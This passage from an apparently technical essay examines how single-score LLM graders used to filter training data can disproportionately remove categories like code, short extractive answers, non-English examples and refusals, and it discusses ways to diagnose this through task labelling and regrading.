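One method was instruction-following difficulty (IFD), the ratio of a model's loss on a response with the instruction to its loss without it. Ivison and colleagues computed both losses with a model they had first tuned on 1,000 examples from the pool. IFD selection normally keeps examples with high values, where the instruction did little to help the model predict the response. *Safactory* describes the reverse, rating examples as higher quality when the instruction helped more, so its IFD results may not apply to the usual version.

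Another method kept the examples on which the original Llama 2 had the highest loss, or perplexity. The table compares both methods with a random sample and with a sample that took the same number of examples from each source, where the source had enough.

| Test | Random | Random, balanced | Highest IFD | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 33.9 | 43.2 | 57.4 | 5.6 |
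| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 81.5 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 80.3 |
| TydiQA (the same, in several languages) | 55.3 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 52.2 | 51.5 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 44.5 | 45.1 | 41.2 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.0 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 25.7 | 32.2 | 27.7 | 21.6 |

The random scores are averages over three runs and the others come from single runs, but ordinary variation between runs would not explain a fall from 81.5 to 17.0 on SQuAD. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that IFD selection worked very well. Mathematics and code scores did not drop relative to the plain random sample, so someone who checked only for a loss in coding because of the AlpaGasus result would also have missed the problem.

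The sources of the selected examples fit these results. IFD strongly favoured ShareGPT, and perplexity favoured FLAN. (One sentence in the discussion reverses these, but the chart caption and the test results support the version given here.) Ivison and colleagues note that training on text written by GPT models tends to raise AlpacaEval scores. The perplexity selection, which had a surplus of FLAN examples, scored only 5.6 on AlpacaEval but nearly matched random selection on SQuAD. Ivison and colleagues report the sources of the selected examples but not their tasks, so we don't know how many passage questions IFD removed.

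The IFD model may have found the answers but stated them in too many words. SQuAD's scoring compares the words in a response with those in a reference answer, which is usually short. If the reference has two words and the model puts both in a 20-word sentence, recall is 100% but precision is only 10%. The combined score, F1, is then 18%, close to the IFD model's score. In early trials, Ivison and colleagues noticed that models often gave correct answers too wordily for this kind of scoring, so they put three worked examples in each prompt. The models tuned on random data evidently followed the examples and answered briefly, but the IFD model may not have. Wordy answers would still be a serious fault in software that extracts names or dates from documents.

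IFD did worse when it had more data to choose from. The model scored 57.9 on SQuAD when IFD selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, and 46.6 when it selected 10,000 from all 5.8 million. Random selection scored about 83.5 in both cases. A larger pool lets a filter choose examples that match its criterion more closely, so a trial on a small sample can understate the loss.

### Selecting for similarity to chat

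Ivison and colleagues also ranked examples by their similarity to a set of sample prompts. They used a language model's internal activations to turn each example into a vector, then picked the examples whose vectors were closest to those of the samples. With samples from all seven tests, this was the best method on average. They then repeated it using only prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of demanding chat requests. Selecting only for similarity to chat resembles using a grader that gives higher scores to one style of exchange, although similarity is not itself a quality score.

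For the Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 of 4.8 million examples were selected and used to tune Llama 3.1 8B. The results differ sharply between the two pools.

| Test | Tülu 2 pool, random | Tülu 2 pool, Arena Hard | Tülu 3 pool, random | Tülu 3 pool, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 33.9 | 59.4 | 75.6 | 84.5 |
| SQuAD | 81.5 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 66.3 |
| TydiQA | 55.3 | 51.8 | 71.1 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 52.2 | 48.1 | 61.6 | 57.0 |
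| BIG-Bench Hard | 44.5 | 43.9 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K | 18.0 | 36.2 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 25.7 | 31.8 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On the Tülu 3 pool, AlpacaEval rose by 9 points, while TydiQA fell by almost 22 and SQuAD by slightly more. As with IFD, the selection more likely dropped examples with short answers drawn from a passage than examples in languages other than English. Losing non-English examples could explain the drop on TydiQA, which covers several languages, but not the drop on SQuAD, which is in English.

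On the Tülu 2 pool, the same rule doubled the GSM8K score and left the SQuAD score unchanged. The pools, the base models and the fraction selected all differed, so it is unclear why the results did too. Ivison and colleagues don't break down the Arena Hard selection from Tülu 3 by source. Someone who had tested the rule on the Tülu 2 pool would have had little reason to expect trouble on the other pool.

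### Code in web text

Developers also filter pretraining text, usually with a small classifier that gives each web page a quality score. This is a single-score filter too, but it scores whole web pages, most of which contain no instruction, and it handles far more data. A loss of code there shows that filtering by a single score can drop a type of content, but it doesn't show how often this happens in instruction data.

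*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies DCLM-fastText, a widely used classifier trained to distinguish instruction-style text and popular Reddit explanations from ordinary web pages. Ma and colleagues compared the classifier's top-scoring 40% of pages with pages chosen at random and pages chosen by their own method, leverage score sampling, which favours pages unlike those already chosen. For each selection, they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens. They repeated the comparison with a mixture of 70% web text and 30% code.

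They measured code ability in bits per byte, the average number of bits that a model needs to encode each byte of a correct program. Lower is better, because a model needs fewer bits when it assigns correct code a higher probability. The language score is average accuracy on seven tests of science and everyday reasoning.

| Choice of web text | Code, web text only | Code, with code data added | Language, web text only | Language, with code data added |
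|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores | 2.564 | 0.625 | 48.9% | 49.9% |
| Quality classifier | 2.668 | 0.637 | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Random | 2.732 | 0.645 | 47.7% | 49.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe the classifier's effect as a collapse in code, and stress that adding code data did not close the gap with their own method, leverage sampling. The added data did narrow the gap, from 0.103 bits per byte to 0.012, or from about 4% to 2%. The classifier also beat random selection on code, both with and without the added data. It gave the best language scores too, so these models did better on both code and language than models trained without quality filtering. In two further trials with other selections of code data, the classifier again trailed leverage sampling, and in one of them it was marginally behind random selection.

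In an appendix, Ma and colleagues counted code-related pages directly, using a simple rule to recognise them, in subsets that each held 40% of about 30 million pages. Dividing each count by the count for the randomly selected subset gives an estimate of the representation ratio.

| Filter | Code-related pages | Representation ratio | Code, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores | 1,879 | 1.87 | 0.625 |
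| DCLM-fastText | 1,544 | 1.54 | 0.637 |
| NemoCurater | 1,378 | 1.37 | 0.638 |
| Random | 1,003 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| QuRater | 837 | 0.83 | 0.640 |
| Dolma3-fastText | 712 | 0.71 | 0.656 |

(The counts may be in thousands, since each subset holds about 12 million pages.)

The study's main classifier increased the share of code, and looks deficient only in comparison with a method that increased it more. QuRater and Dolma3-fastText cut code below its original share. QuRater is more relevant here because it learned its ratings from a language model's judgements. Its ratio of 0.83 is a smaller loss than the 0.67 for code in Alpaca. Filters that kept more code generally produced models that were better at code. The one exception was the QuRater model, which beat the model trained on randomly selected pages despite training on fewer code-related pages. The number of examples in a category is a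 useful guide to what a model will learn, but the choice of examples within it also matters.

### Topics and kinds of web page

FineWeb-Edu is a closer analogy to a grader, because its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade web pages for educational value and trained a classifier to reproduce the grades. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares the topics before and after filtering. The shares of education and history rose, while those of business, finance, law and entertainment fell. That is expected from a filter for educational value, but someone who saw only the word "quality" might not expect it to leave a model with less legal or financial text.

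Filtering also affects test scores. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports training one trial model on FineWeb-Edu and another on the DCLM web data, each with 350 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on MMLU and two sets of science questions, while the DCLM model did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday knowledge. A model trained on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored close to the better of the two on most of these tests.

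*Organize the Web* (2025) measures how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of pages. The researchers sorted web pages by topic and format, measured the mix each filter produced, and then built a dataset with the same mix by choosing pages at random within each group. For FineWeb-Edu, copying the mix recovered 73% of the filter's gain on one benchmark measure and 84% on another. For DCLM-fastText, the figures were 56% and 35%. Much of FineWeb-Edu's gain therefore came from changing the mix rather than from choosing better pages within each group. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a grader for instruction data. It would show how much of the filter's benefit comes from keeping more essays and fewer short answers.

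### Small languages, rare formats and refusals

For several categories that a developer might worry about, the evidence is thin or absent.

Most of the work on small languages concerns pretraining. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied quality filters that did not use a language model as grader to Wikipedia in many languages. The filters removed a larger share of the smaller editions. The researchers then trained tiny models in 50 languages and tested them on sorting texts by topic. For most languages, filtering changed the score by less than 0.05 in either direction, and filtered text beat a random sample of the same size. Where the filters removed much of an already small edition, performance could suffer, even though much of the discarded text looked machine-made. This is consistent with the Alpaca case, where the size of the cut accounted for most of the lost code.

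A quality score can also be unreliable in languages with little good text to learn from. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, found that classifiers trained on many languages together matched or beat single-language classifiers for languages with little data. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extended an English classifier to more than 100 languages by scoring machine-translated text. Models trained on the selected data performed about as well as those using existing methods, and no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. A score developed for English can therefore work in other languages, at least for web text.

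For instruction data, Djuhera and colleagues report that the language of an example had a negligible correlation with its quality scores. But because 95% of Tülu and 99% of SmolTalk is in English, the correlation can be small even if a filter drops a disproportionate share of the examples in other languages. For example, if 1% of a pool is in other languages and those examples score half a standard deviation lower than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.05. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a filter that keeps the top 40% of the pool would keep only about 23% of those examples. No study appears to have published retention rates by language for a grader applied to instruction data.

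The same is true of rare formats, such as answers that must be a table, a single label or JSON. The SQuAD results suggest that very short answers are vulnerable to filtering, but those results come from testing the model, not from counting the examples.

The most worrying gap is in refusals and other safety examples, because a developer may not notice they are missing until a model complies with a dangerous request. Djuhera and colleagues also found a negligible correlation between quality and safety tags, but the tags came from Llama Guard 2, which flags unsafe content, and it marked 97% of Tülu as safe. About 12% of the Tülu 3 mixture comes from three sources designed to teach models when to refuse and how to resist manipulation. Most of those examples must therefore carry the same "safe" tag as ordinary examples, so the correlation can't show how they scored for quality. Ivison and colleagues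 had the same three sources in their Tülu 3 pool but did not analyse the safety of their models. Nobody appears to have reported how many refusals a quality filter keeps.

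## Why one score can remove a whole kind of task

A filter can cut one category much harder than the rest for at least five reasons. The rubric may suit other tasks better, or the grader may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores may be so coarse that a slight preference determines which examples are kept. The category may be so small that even an unbiased draw could drop most of it, or its examples may really be worse. All five produce the same low retention rate, but they need different responses. For example, if a category is full of broken programs, changing the rubric won't fix them.

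### Rubrics that reward detail

A developer usually applies one rubric to every task, and common rubrics reward qualities that some tasks don't need. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rates instruction examples for rarity, complexity and informativeness, then gives an overall rating. A correct translation of a common phrase has none of these qualities. A rating prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) averages marks out of 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. If a grader used it on a request to find the date in a contract, a reply giving only the correct date might earn 10 each for relevance, accuracy and clarity, 8 for logic and 2 for depth, which averages 8.0. An essay with a factual error might earn 8 for accuracy and 9 for everything else, which averages 8.8. A threshold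 of 8.5 would drop the correct date and keep the essay.

Some graders reward detail even when the instruction rules it out. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) describes a request to summarise code without extensive detail. The response listed identifier names and internal steps, and the grader praised how completely it matched the code.

*CodeScaler* (2026) trained a model to score programs and compared its scores with the results of running them. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the model rated the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. But in 166 groups of solutions to the same problem, the lowest-scoring solution was correct. These underrated solutions were about half as long as the incorrect ones that came last in other groups. In one case, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while an incorrect one of 661 characters, with a comment on almost every step,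 scored 7.53.

Longer responses don't always score higher, though. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses only 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold. Not all scorers favour prose, either. Djuhera and colleagues also scored single-exchange responses with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to rate responses. Mathematics and coding responses almost always scored zero or more, while many advice, brainstorming and creative writing responses scored far below zero, so a threshold at zero would have favoured code.

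If the rubric is causing the loss, the dropped answers will be correct but short, and longer answers in the same category will be kept more often. Any explanations the grader gives will cite missing detail rather than errors. Rescoring a few hundred examples only on whether the response does what the instruction requires should close much of the gap in retention between this category and the others.

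### Answers the grader cannot check

A grader normally judges a program without running it, and a proof without a verified answer to compare it with. Its accuracy depends heavily on the task and the model.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing circuits. It used 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct and one faulty module, with labels confirmed by simulation. The models saw one module at a time and judged whether it met its specification. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) ran a similar test with six current models on short Python and Java programs.

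| Task | Grader | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and Java | Average of six 2026 models | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Verilog | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Verilog | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Verilog | GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Verilog | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Verilog | Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |

A filter that kept only what the grader called correct would retain 98% of the correct Verilog modules with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the grader, but only 41% with GPT-4.1. Mahmud traced the false rejections to misapplied Verilog rules, requirements that weren't in the specification, and objections to legal constructs. Asking again did not help, because most of the errors were systematic. When three of the models graded each item five times, each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93–94% of the items.

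The order of the output mattered more. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the logic and give its reasons before the verdict, but did not improve when it was told to trace the logic afterward. The AlpaGasus prompt used the weaker order, with the score before the explanation.

Current graders make few mistakes of this kind on short programs in common languages. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reported much worse results for the older models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored between 52% and 78% at judging solutions to HumanEval problems. Better models explain some of the difference, and better labels may explain some too, because Farrag found many errors in benchmarks of this type. Developers have more reason to worry about these mistakes if they inherit a dataset filtered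 by an older model or filter code in a specialised language.

A grader that is lenient overall can still remove good mathematics solutions. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, 60–65% of the errors made by the best three models were acceptances of wrong answers. But the false rejections clustered on mathematics and general reasoning, sometimes because a correct solution used unusual notation or an uncommon derivation.

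Longer solutions are harder to mark. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), no judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of students' written solutions, and the two strongest judges were off by at least two points on more than a quarter of them. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) asks for a proof of a false statement in algebra, and nearly every leading judge gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to invented proofs that human markers scored at zero. In another problem, where the claim was partly false, judges took marks off solvers who pointed this out.

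Graders can still be useful for technical subjects. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Gemini's marks for structured physics questions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with human marks, even when Gemini wasn't given a model answer.

Counting examples by category shows only some of this damage. A category shrinks when the grader rejects correct answers, but its share still looks normal when the grader accepts wrong ones. If a category shrank because of false rejections, many of the dropped answers will pass when someone runs or checks them, and the grader's explanations will describe defects that don't exist.

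### How a stricter threshold magnifies a small bias

Either problem may lower a category's scores only slightly. How much the category then loses depends on how strict the filter is.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A small category has the same spread as the whole pool, but its mean is lower by d standard deviations. The filter sets its threshold t standard deviations above the pool's mean. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The filter then keeps 1 − Φ(t) of the pool. The threshold lies t + d standard deviations above the category's own mean, so the filter keeps 1 − Φ(t + d) of the category. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the representation ratio:

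R = (1 − Φ(t + d)) / (1 − Φ(t))

The AlpaGasus filter kept 17.75% of the pool and 11.84% of the code examples, which corresponds to a d of about 0.258. A bias of this size is hard to notice by reading examples, because a code example would still outscore a random one from the pool about 43% of the time. Here is its effect at different thresholds.

| Share of the pool kept | Threshold (t) | Share of the category kept | Representation ratio |
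|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.84 | 72% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 17.75% | 0.92 | 11.8% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.9% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.49% | 0.49 |

The grader's bias is the same in every row, but the ratio falls because the curve thins out faster and faster towards its upper end. The same shift therefore removes a larger fraction of the examples above a higher threshold. A developer who tests a filter by keeping the top half of a pool and then tightens it to the top 1% should expect a much larger loss than the test suggested. This fits the results of Ivison and colleagues, whose IFD filter did more damage when it selected from a larger pool.

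A category's share of the data can also shrink when its average score is no lower than the pool's. If its mean equals the pool's but its scores spread only 80% as widely, it keeps its full share when the filter takes the top half. It keeps 70% of that share when the filter takes the top 17.75%, and 18% when it takes the top 1%. A grader that gives middling scores to work it can't judge would produce this pattern, and comparing average scores by category would not reveal it.

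### Scores that bunch together

Real scores rarely follow a smooth bell curve. For *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a library of short pieces of practical guidance for AI agents and had GPT-5.2 score 114,565 of them from 1 to 5. About 82.1% received exactly 4. Since the average was 3.91, only about 5% can have received a 5. A threshold of 4 would keep almost nine-tenths of the scored pieces and a threshold of 5 about a twentieth, so no threshold could select the best fifth.

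A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. When GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* merges its ratings of 1 to 4 into the lowest class and its ratings of 9 and 10 into the highest.

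Ties arise partly because a grader reports a single score even when several are plausible. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the most probable score discards the other probabilities. This can also turn a small difference in expected score into a full point. Suppose a grader gives a typical essay a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4, and gives a typical program the reverse. The expected scores are 4.55 and 4.45, but if the grader always reports the likelier score, the essay gets 5 and the program gets 4. A threshold of 5 would then keep all such essays and drop all such programs.

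How much scores bunch together depends on the grader and the material. For solutions to research-level mathematics in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the GPT-OSS models used most of a 10-point scale, while Qwen3-235B-A22B gave scores close to 10. On the audio data in *Bagpiper*, GPT-OSS-120B gave the higher scores of the two. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that 13 of 25 judges used all five points of a coherence scale and the other 12 used four. However, a judge that uses every point can still give four-fifths of its scores to one of them.

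When examples have the same score, a filter must choose among them by something other than quality. Many sorting routines leave ties in their original order, so a program that sorts by score and takes the first 10,000 may favour whichever dataset came first in the file. Noisy scores make this worse. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times with some randomness in their output, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one.

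A histogram of the scores shows this cause clearly as a tall spike at or just below the threshold, like the one at 4.0 in the Alpaca data. Moving the threshold by one step then changes the category's retention rate a lot.

### Categories too small to survive a fair draw

A filter can drop every example in a small category even if it isn't biased against that category. If it keeps a fraction r of the pool and every example is equally likely to be kept, the chance that it drops all n examples in a category is about (1 − r)ⁿ.

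| Examples in the category | Filter keeps 50% | Filter keeps 17.75% | Filter keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 38% | 95% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 2% | 82% |
| 100 | almost none | almost none | 37% |
| 300 | almost none | almost none | 5% |

When a pool has many rare tasks, some are likely to disappear by chance. With 50 categories of ten examples each, a filter that kept a random 17.75% of examples would empty about seven categories. Someone who noticed only those seven might wrongly blame the grader.

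Drawing many random subsets of the same size as the selected one shows how often the category disappears by chance. If it often does, its absence from the selected subset is not evidence of bias. The trained model still gets no examples of the category, and a fairer rubric would not prevent that.

### When the examples really are worse

A filter may be right to shrink a category if its data are bad. If 40% of the programs in a pool work and 80% of all its examples are sound, a filter that removed exactly the faulty examples would give code a representation ratio of 0.5. So a ratio below 1 does not by itself show that the grader is at fault.

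There is some evidence that removing bad code helps. *DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to score pretraining code. The filter removed configuration files full of fixed values, files that were mostly data, automatically generated code and code with little logic. With the same amount of training, the model scored 45.8 on MBPP, a test of basic Python problems, compared with 42.4 under rule-based filtering. Scores on HumanEval and a stricter version of it barely changed.

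This result supports grading code against other code with a rubric written for code. It gives much less support for ranking programs against essays with a general rubric, because Qin and colleagues didn't let the filter replace code with prose. Even a category with many faults usually contains some good examples, and a grader that can recognise them should keep them instead of marking down the whole category.

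### Running or regrading a sample

To test the objection, developers can draw random samples of the kept and dropped examples from the affected category and mix them with the scores hidden. They can then run the code against tests, or ask experts to regrade answers that a program can't check. With 200 examples in each sample, the margin of error on a pass rate is at most about seven percentage points. The code in Alpaca wouldn't need sampling, since the keyword count found only 718 examples.

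| Dropped examples | Kept examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The grader removed bad data |
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The filter removed good data because of the rubric, a grading error, a tie or chance |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The category is poor, and the grader can't find the good examples in it |

If the dropped examples are mostly correct, asking the original grader whether each one is correct helps to separate the two kinds of bias. The grader can't check the answer if it marks a working program as broken. If it marks the program as working but still scores it low, its rubric doesn't suit the task.

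The tests need checking too. Farrag found that the released code for one benchmark, MBPP, defined its test assertions but never ran them. Counterexamples later exposed faults in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the graders appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring but only 5.9% after the labels were corrected, so most of the apparent bias against correct code came from bad labels. *CodeScaler* describes a problem that allowed inputs up to 30 but had tests that stopped at 9, so a program far too slow for the larger inputs passed.

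Automatic marking of mathematics has similar faults. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examines 127 disagreements between a strict answer checker and a language-model judge. It attributes about 68% to the checker or to a defective reference answer, for instance when the same value appeared in two algebraic forms. In several other cases, the judge wrongly gave credit to responses that stopped before reaching an answer. People should therefore read the disputed cases.

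They should also be wary of scoring answers by their similarity to a reference answer. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), where AI agents reproduced code from research papers, when the judge and humans disagreed, the judge had nearly always rejected a solution that the humans accepted, often because the code differed from the reference. A wrong reference is worse. When the physics study gave judges a deliberately false solution, their average error rose from between 0.04 and 0.12 of the available marks to between 0.29 and 0.60.

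Correct examples vary in how useful they are for training. A one-line program can be right and teach very little, as the response-length results of Necula and colleagues suggest. Regrading can therefore show that a filter removed sound data, but only a training run can show whether losing that data makes the model worse.

### When the filter and the test share a blind spot

Developers often use one language model to choose the training data and a similar one to judge the result. If both reward the same irrelevant trait, the filter will seem to work even when it has done harm.

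Suppose that both give credit for detail, as the AlpaGasus grader and judge may have done, and that the trained model learns to supply it. In symbols, the change in the judge's score is roughly

ΔJ = Δq + c × Δs

where Δq is the change in real quality, Δs is the change in detail, and c is the credit that the judge gives for detail. If quality falls by 0.1, detail rises by 0.4 and c is 0.5, the score rises by 0.1. The same happens with correctness: a judge that can't spot a broken program during filtering is unlikely to spot one in the trained model's answers.

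Judging with a different model from the one used for filtering may not be enough, because both can have the same biases. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge underestimated the correctness of code written by people and that judges tended to overestimate code written by language models. A filter with this bias would favour model-written code, and a judge with the same bias would give high scores to a model trained to imitate that code. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a different kind of scoring model and found that both were least accurate on grammar and most accurate on cohesion.

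Zhao and colleagues took more precautions than most. They used a second judge from a different company, PaLM-2, which rules out a quirk of GPT-4 but not a bias toward detail that both judges share. Their tests of factual knowledge and reasoning have fixed answers, so they are better evidence that the longer responses did no harm.

A shared blind spot may be only partial. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) inserted known biases into answers and trained a model on the ones that still scored highest. Training on ten clean answers raised the model's average score from a GPT judge from 8.06 to about 8.85. Training on ten of the biased answers raised it only to 8.26, and training on fifty raised it to 8.46. The judges had scored the biased answers highly one at a time, but the GPT judge scored the model trained on them lower than the one trained on clean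 answers.

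## Labelling the data by task before anything is removed

Regrading a sample can show why a category shrank, but the developer first has to know that it shrank. Finding that out requires a task label on every example in the pool, including those the filter will drop. A developer who labels only the selected subset may learn that 0.9% of it is code, but not whether the filter kept most of the code or almost none.

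A team that keeps the whole pool can still label it after filtering, but may then count only the examples in a subject where the model did badly, as Chen and colleagues did with code. Writing the list of categories before anyone sees the scores avoids that problem. Filtering each category separately also requires labels from the start.

The label should depend on the instruction and the input, not on the response. A coding request with an empty response is still a coding request, and the developer should count it as one when the filter drops it. The developer should store each label with the example's score and keep both for the dropped examples.

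### Where labels can come from

| Method | Cost | Typical error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source names | None | Treating a mixed dataset as one task | Tasks within a dataset |
| Keywords | Almost none | Words with a second meaning | Examples that don't use the words |
| Open-ended tags | A model call per example, then merging | Several names for one task | Rare tags, if someone discards them |
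| Fixed list of categories | A model call per example, or a small trained classifier | Confusing similar categories | Tasks that aren't on the list |
| Clusters | Computing the groups, then reading them | Groups that mix tasks | Differences in format |

Most large pools combine public datasets, so each example already has a source name that can serve as a task label. The name works well for a set of school mathematics problems but poorly for a collection of conversations. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) reports that nearly 30% of ShareGPT consists of coding tasks, although an earlier study had treated it as general chat. If a filter removed all of that code, a count by source would show only a moderate cut to a chat dataset. *Topic Over Source* (2025) likewise favours topics over sources for mixing pretraining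 text. The source is still worth recording because it can reveal a filter that breaks ties in favour of whichever dataset came first in the file.

Chen and colleagues' keyword search used four programming language names, so it misses SQL and requests such as "a function that reverses a string" if the answer never names its language. It can also match unrelated text, such as a question about pet pythons. Adding pieces of code such as `def` and `SELECT` to the list would help find the missed examples. Keyword searches are quick and easy to repeat, which makes them a useful check on other methods.

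A language model can also make up its own open-ended tags. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the intentions behind each request in a sample from 17 instruction datasets. It tagged a request to list three healthy breakfast foods with "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health".

ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 different tags. Some differed only in spelling, some were needlessly specific, and some, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", tended to appear together. Lu and colleagues first dropped every tag with fewer than 20 uses, which left 8,541. They then merged variants, leaving 6,587, and combined tags that nearly always occurred together.

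Removing infrequent tags before merging similar ones can lose rare tasks. Suppose that ChatGPT describes 60 requests for regular expressions in four ways, using each tag 15 times. All four tags fall below the cutoff, so the task disappears. If the tags were merged first, the combined tag would have 60 uses and the task would be kept.

GPT-4 judged all the tags correct for 96.1% of 2,000 sampled requests. In another 2,000 cases, it judged that a tag had the same meaning across a sample of requests 86.6% of the time. Neither figure accounts for missing tags, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have left some out. They trained a 7B model to do the tagging more cheaply and compared its tags with the originals using F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing tags. The model scored 31.8% for exact matches and 73.4% when close synonyms counted. Counts from two taggers are therefore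 not comparable until someone maps both sets of tags to the same list.

Mirza and colleagues use a fixed list of seven categories: mathematics, coding, generation (which includes summaries and role play), reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extraction. Two people sorted the 80 MT-Bench questions into these categories with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used the same questions to test language models prompted with the list and small classifiers trained on about 250 examples per category.

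| Labeller | Method | Accuracy | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | Prompted | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Stella, 400M parameters | Trained | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Bilingual-embedding-large | Trained | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Stella, 1.5B parameters | Trained | 0.66 | 0.60 |

They chose the smaller Stella classifier, which came close to GPT-4o and is more efficient. Their scores of 0.88 and 0.85 differ by only two or three questions, too few to rank the two models. MT-Bench also spreads its questions over eight kinds of task, so this test can't measure how often a labeller would mislabel ordinary requests as code in a pool where code is rare.

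A trained classifier is fast enough to label any current pool by task. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) describes one that sorts about 5,200 requests a second into 60 categories on four GPUs. At that rate, labelling the 5.8 million examples in the Tülu 2 pool would take less than 20 minutes.

A classifier can be accurate on average and still label one category poorly. *Organize the Web* trained a small classifier to reproduce Llama-3.1-405B's labels for the format of web pages. The two models agreed on 91.8% of pages overall but only 80.5% in the worst category, and both figures exclude pages on which Llama was less than 75% confident. Llama changed its answer on about 3% of pages when the categories and worked examples came in a different order. The paper therefore shuffled the order for every page so that position would not favour any category.

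**Clustering** needs no list of categories. A model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and an algorithm groups the embeddings. Someone then has to read examples from each group to decide what it contains. A language model can suggest names for the groups, but *Topic Over Source* cites a study in which people found only about half of ChatGPT's topic names useful.

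Clustering can reveal tasks that nobody thought to list. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applied fixed categories and clustering to 202,590 conversations from four countries. The clusters showed that translation between Urdu and English was the largest theme in Pakistan, which a general translation category would hide.

Clusters are much worse at separating formats than topics. In *Organize the Web*, 24 clusters of web pages matched topics with a score of 0.46 and formats with a score of 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Using 576 clusters barely changed these scores. If instruction data behave the same way, a request for the date of the French Revolution will share a cluster with a request for an essay about it. A filter could then drop the short answers in every cluster without any one cluster losing an unusually large share of its examples.

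For most pools, a fixed list is the best basis for counting, with clusters to find categories that the list lacks.

### How label errors hide a loss

A labeller can be right 98% of the time and still hide most of a loss. Suppose the Alpaca counts are exact, so that 85 of the 718 code examples and 17.8% of the 51,284 other examples survive filtering. Suppose also that a labeller finds all the code but mislabels 2% of the other examples as code, and that these survive at the same 17.8% rate.

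| | In the pool | Surviving | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real code | 718 | 85 | 11.8% |
| Other examples labelled as code | 1,026 | 183 | 17.8% |
| Everything labelled as code | 1,744 | 268 | 15.4% |

The gap between code and the whole pool shrinks from 5.9 percentage points to 2.4, and the representation ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.87. In general,

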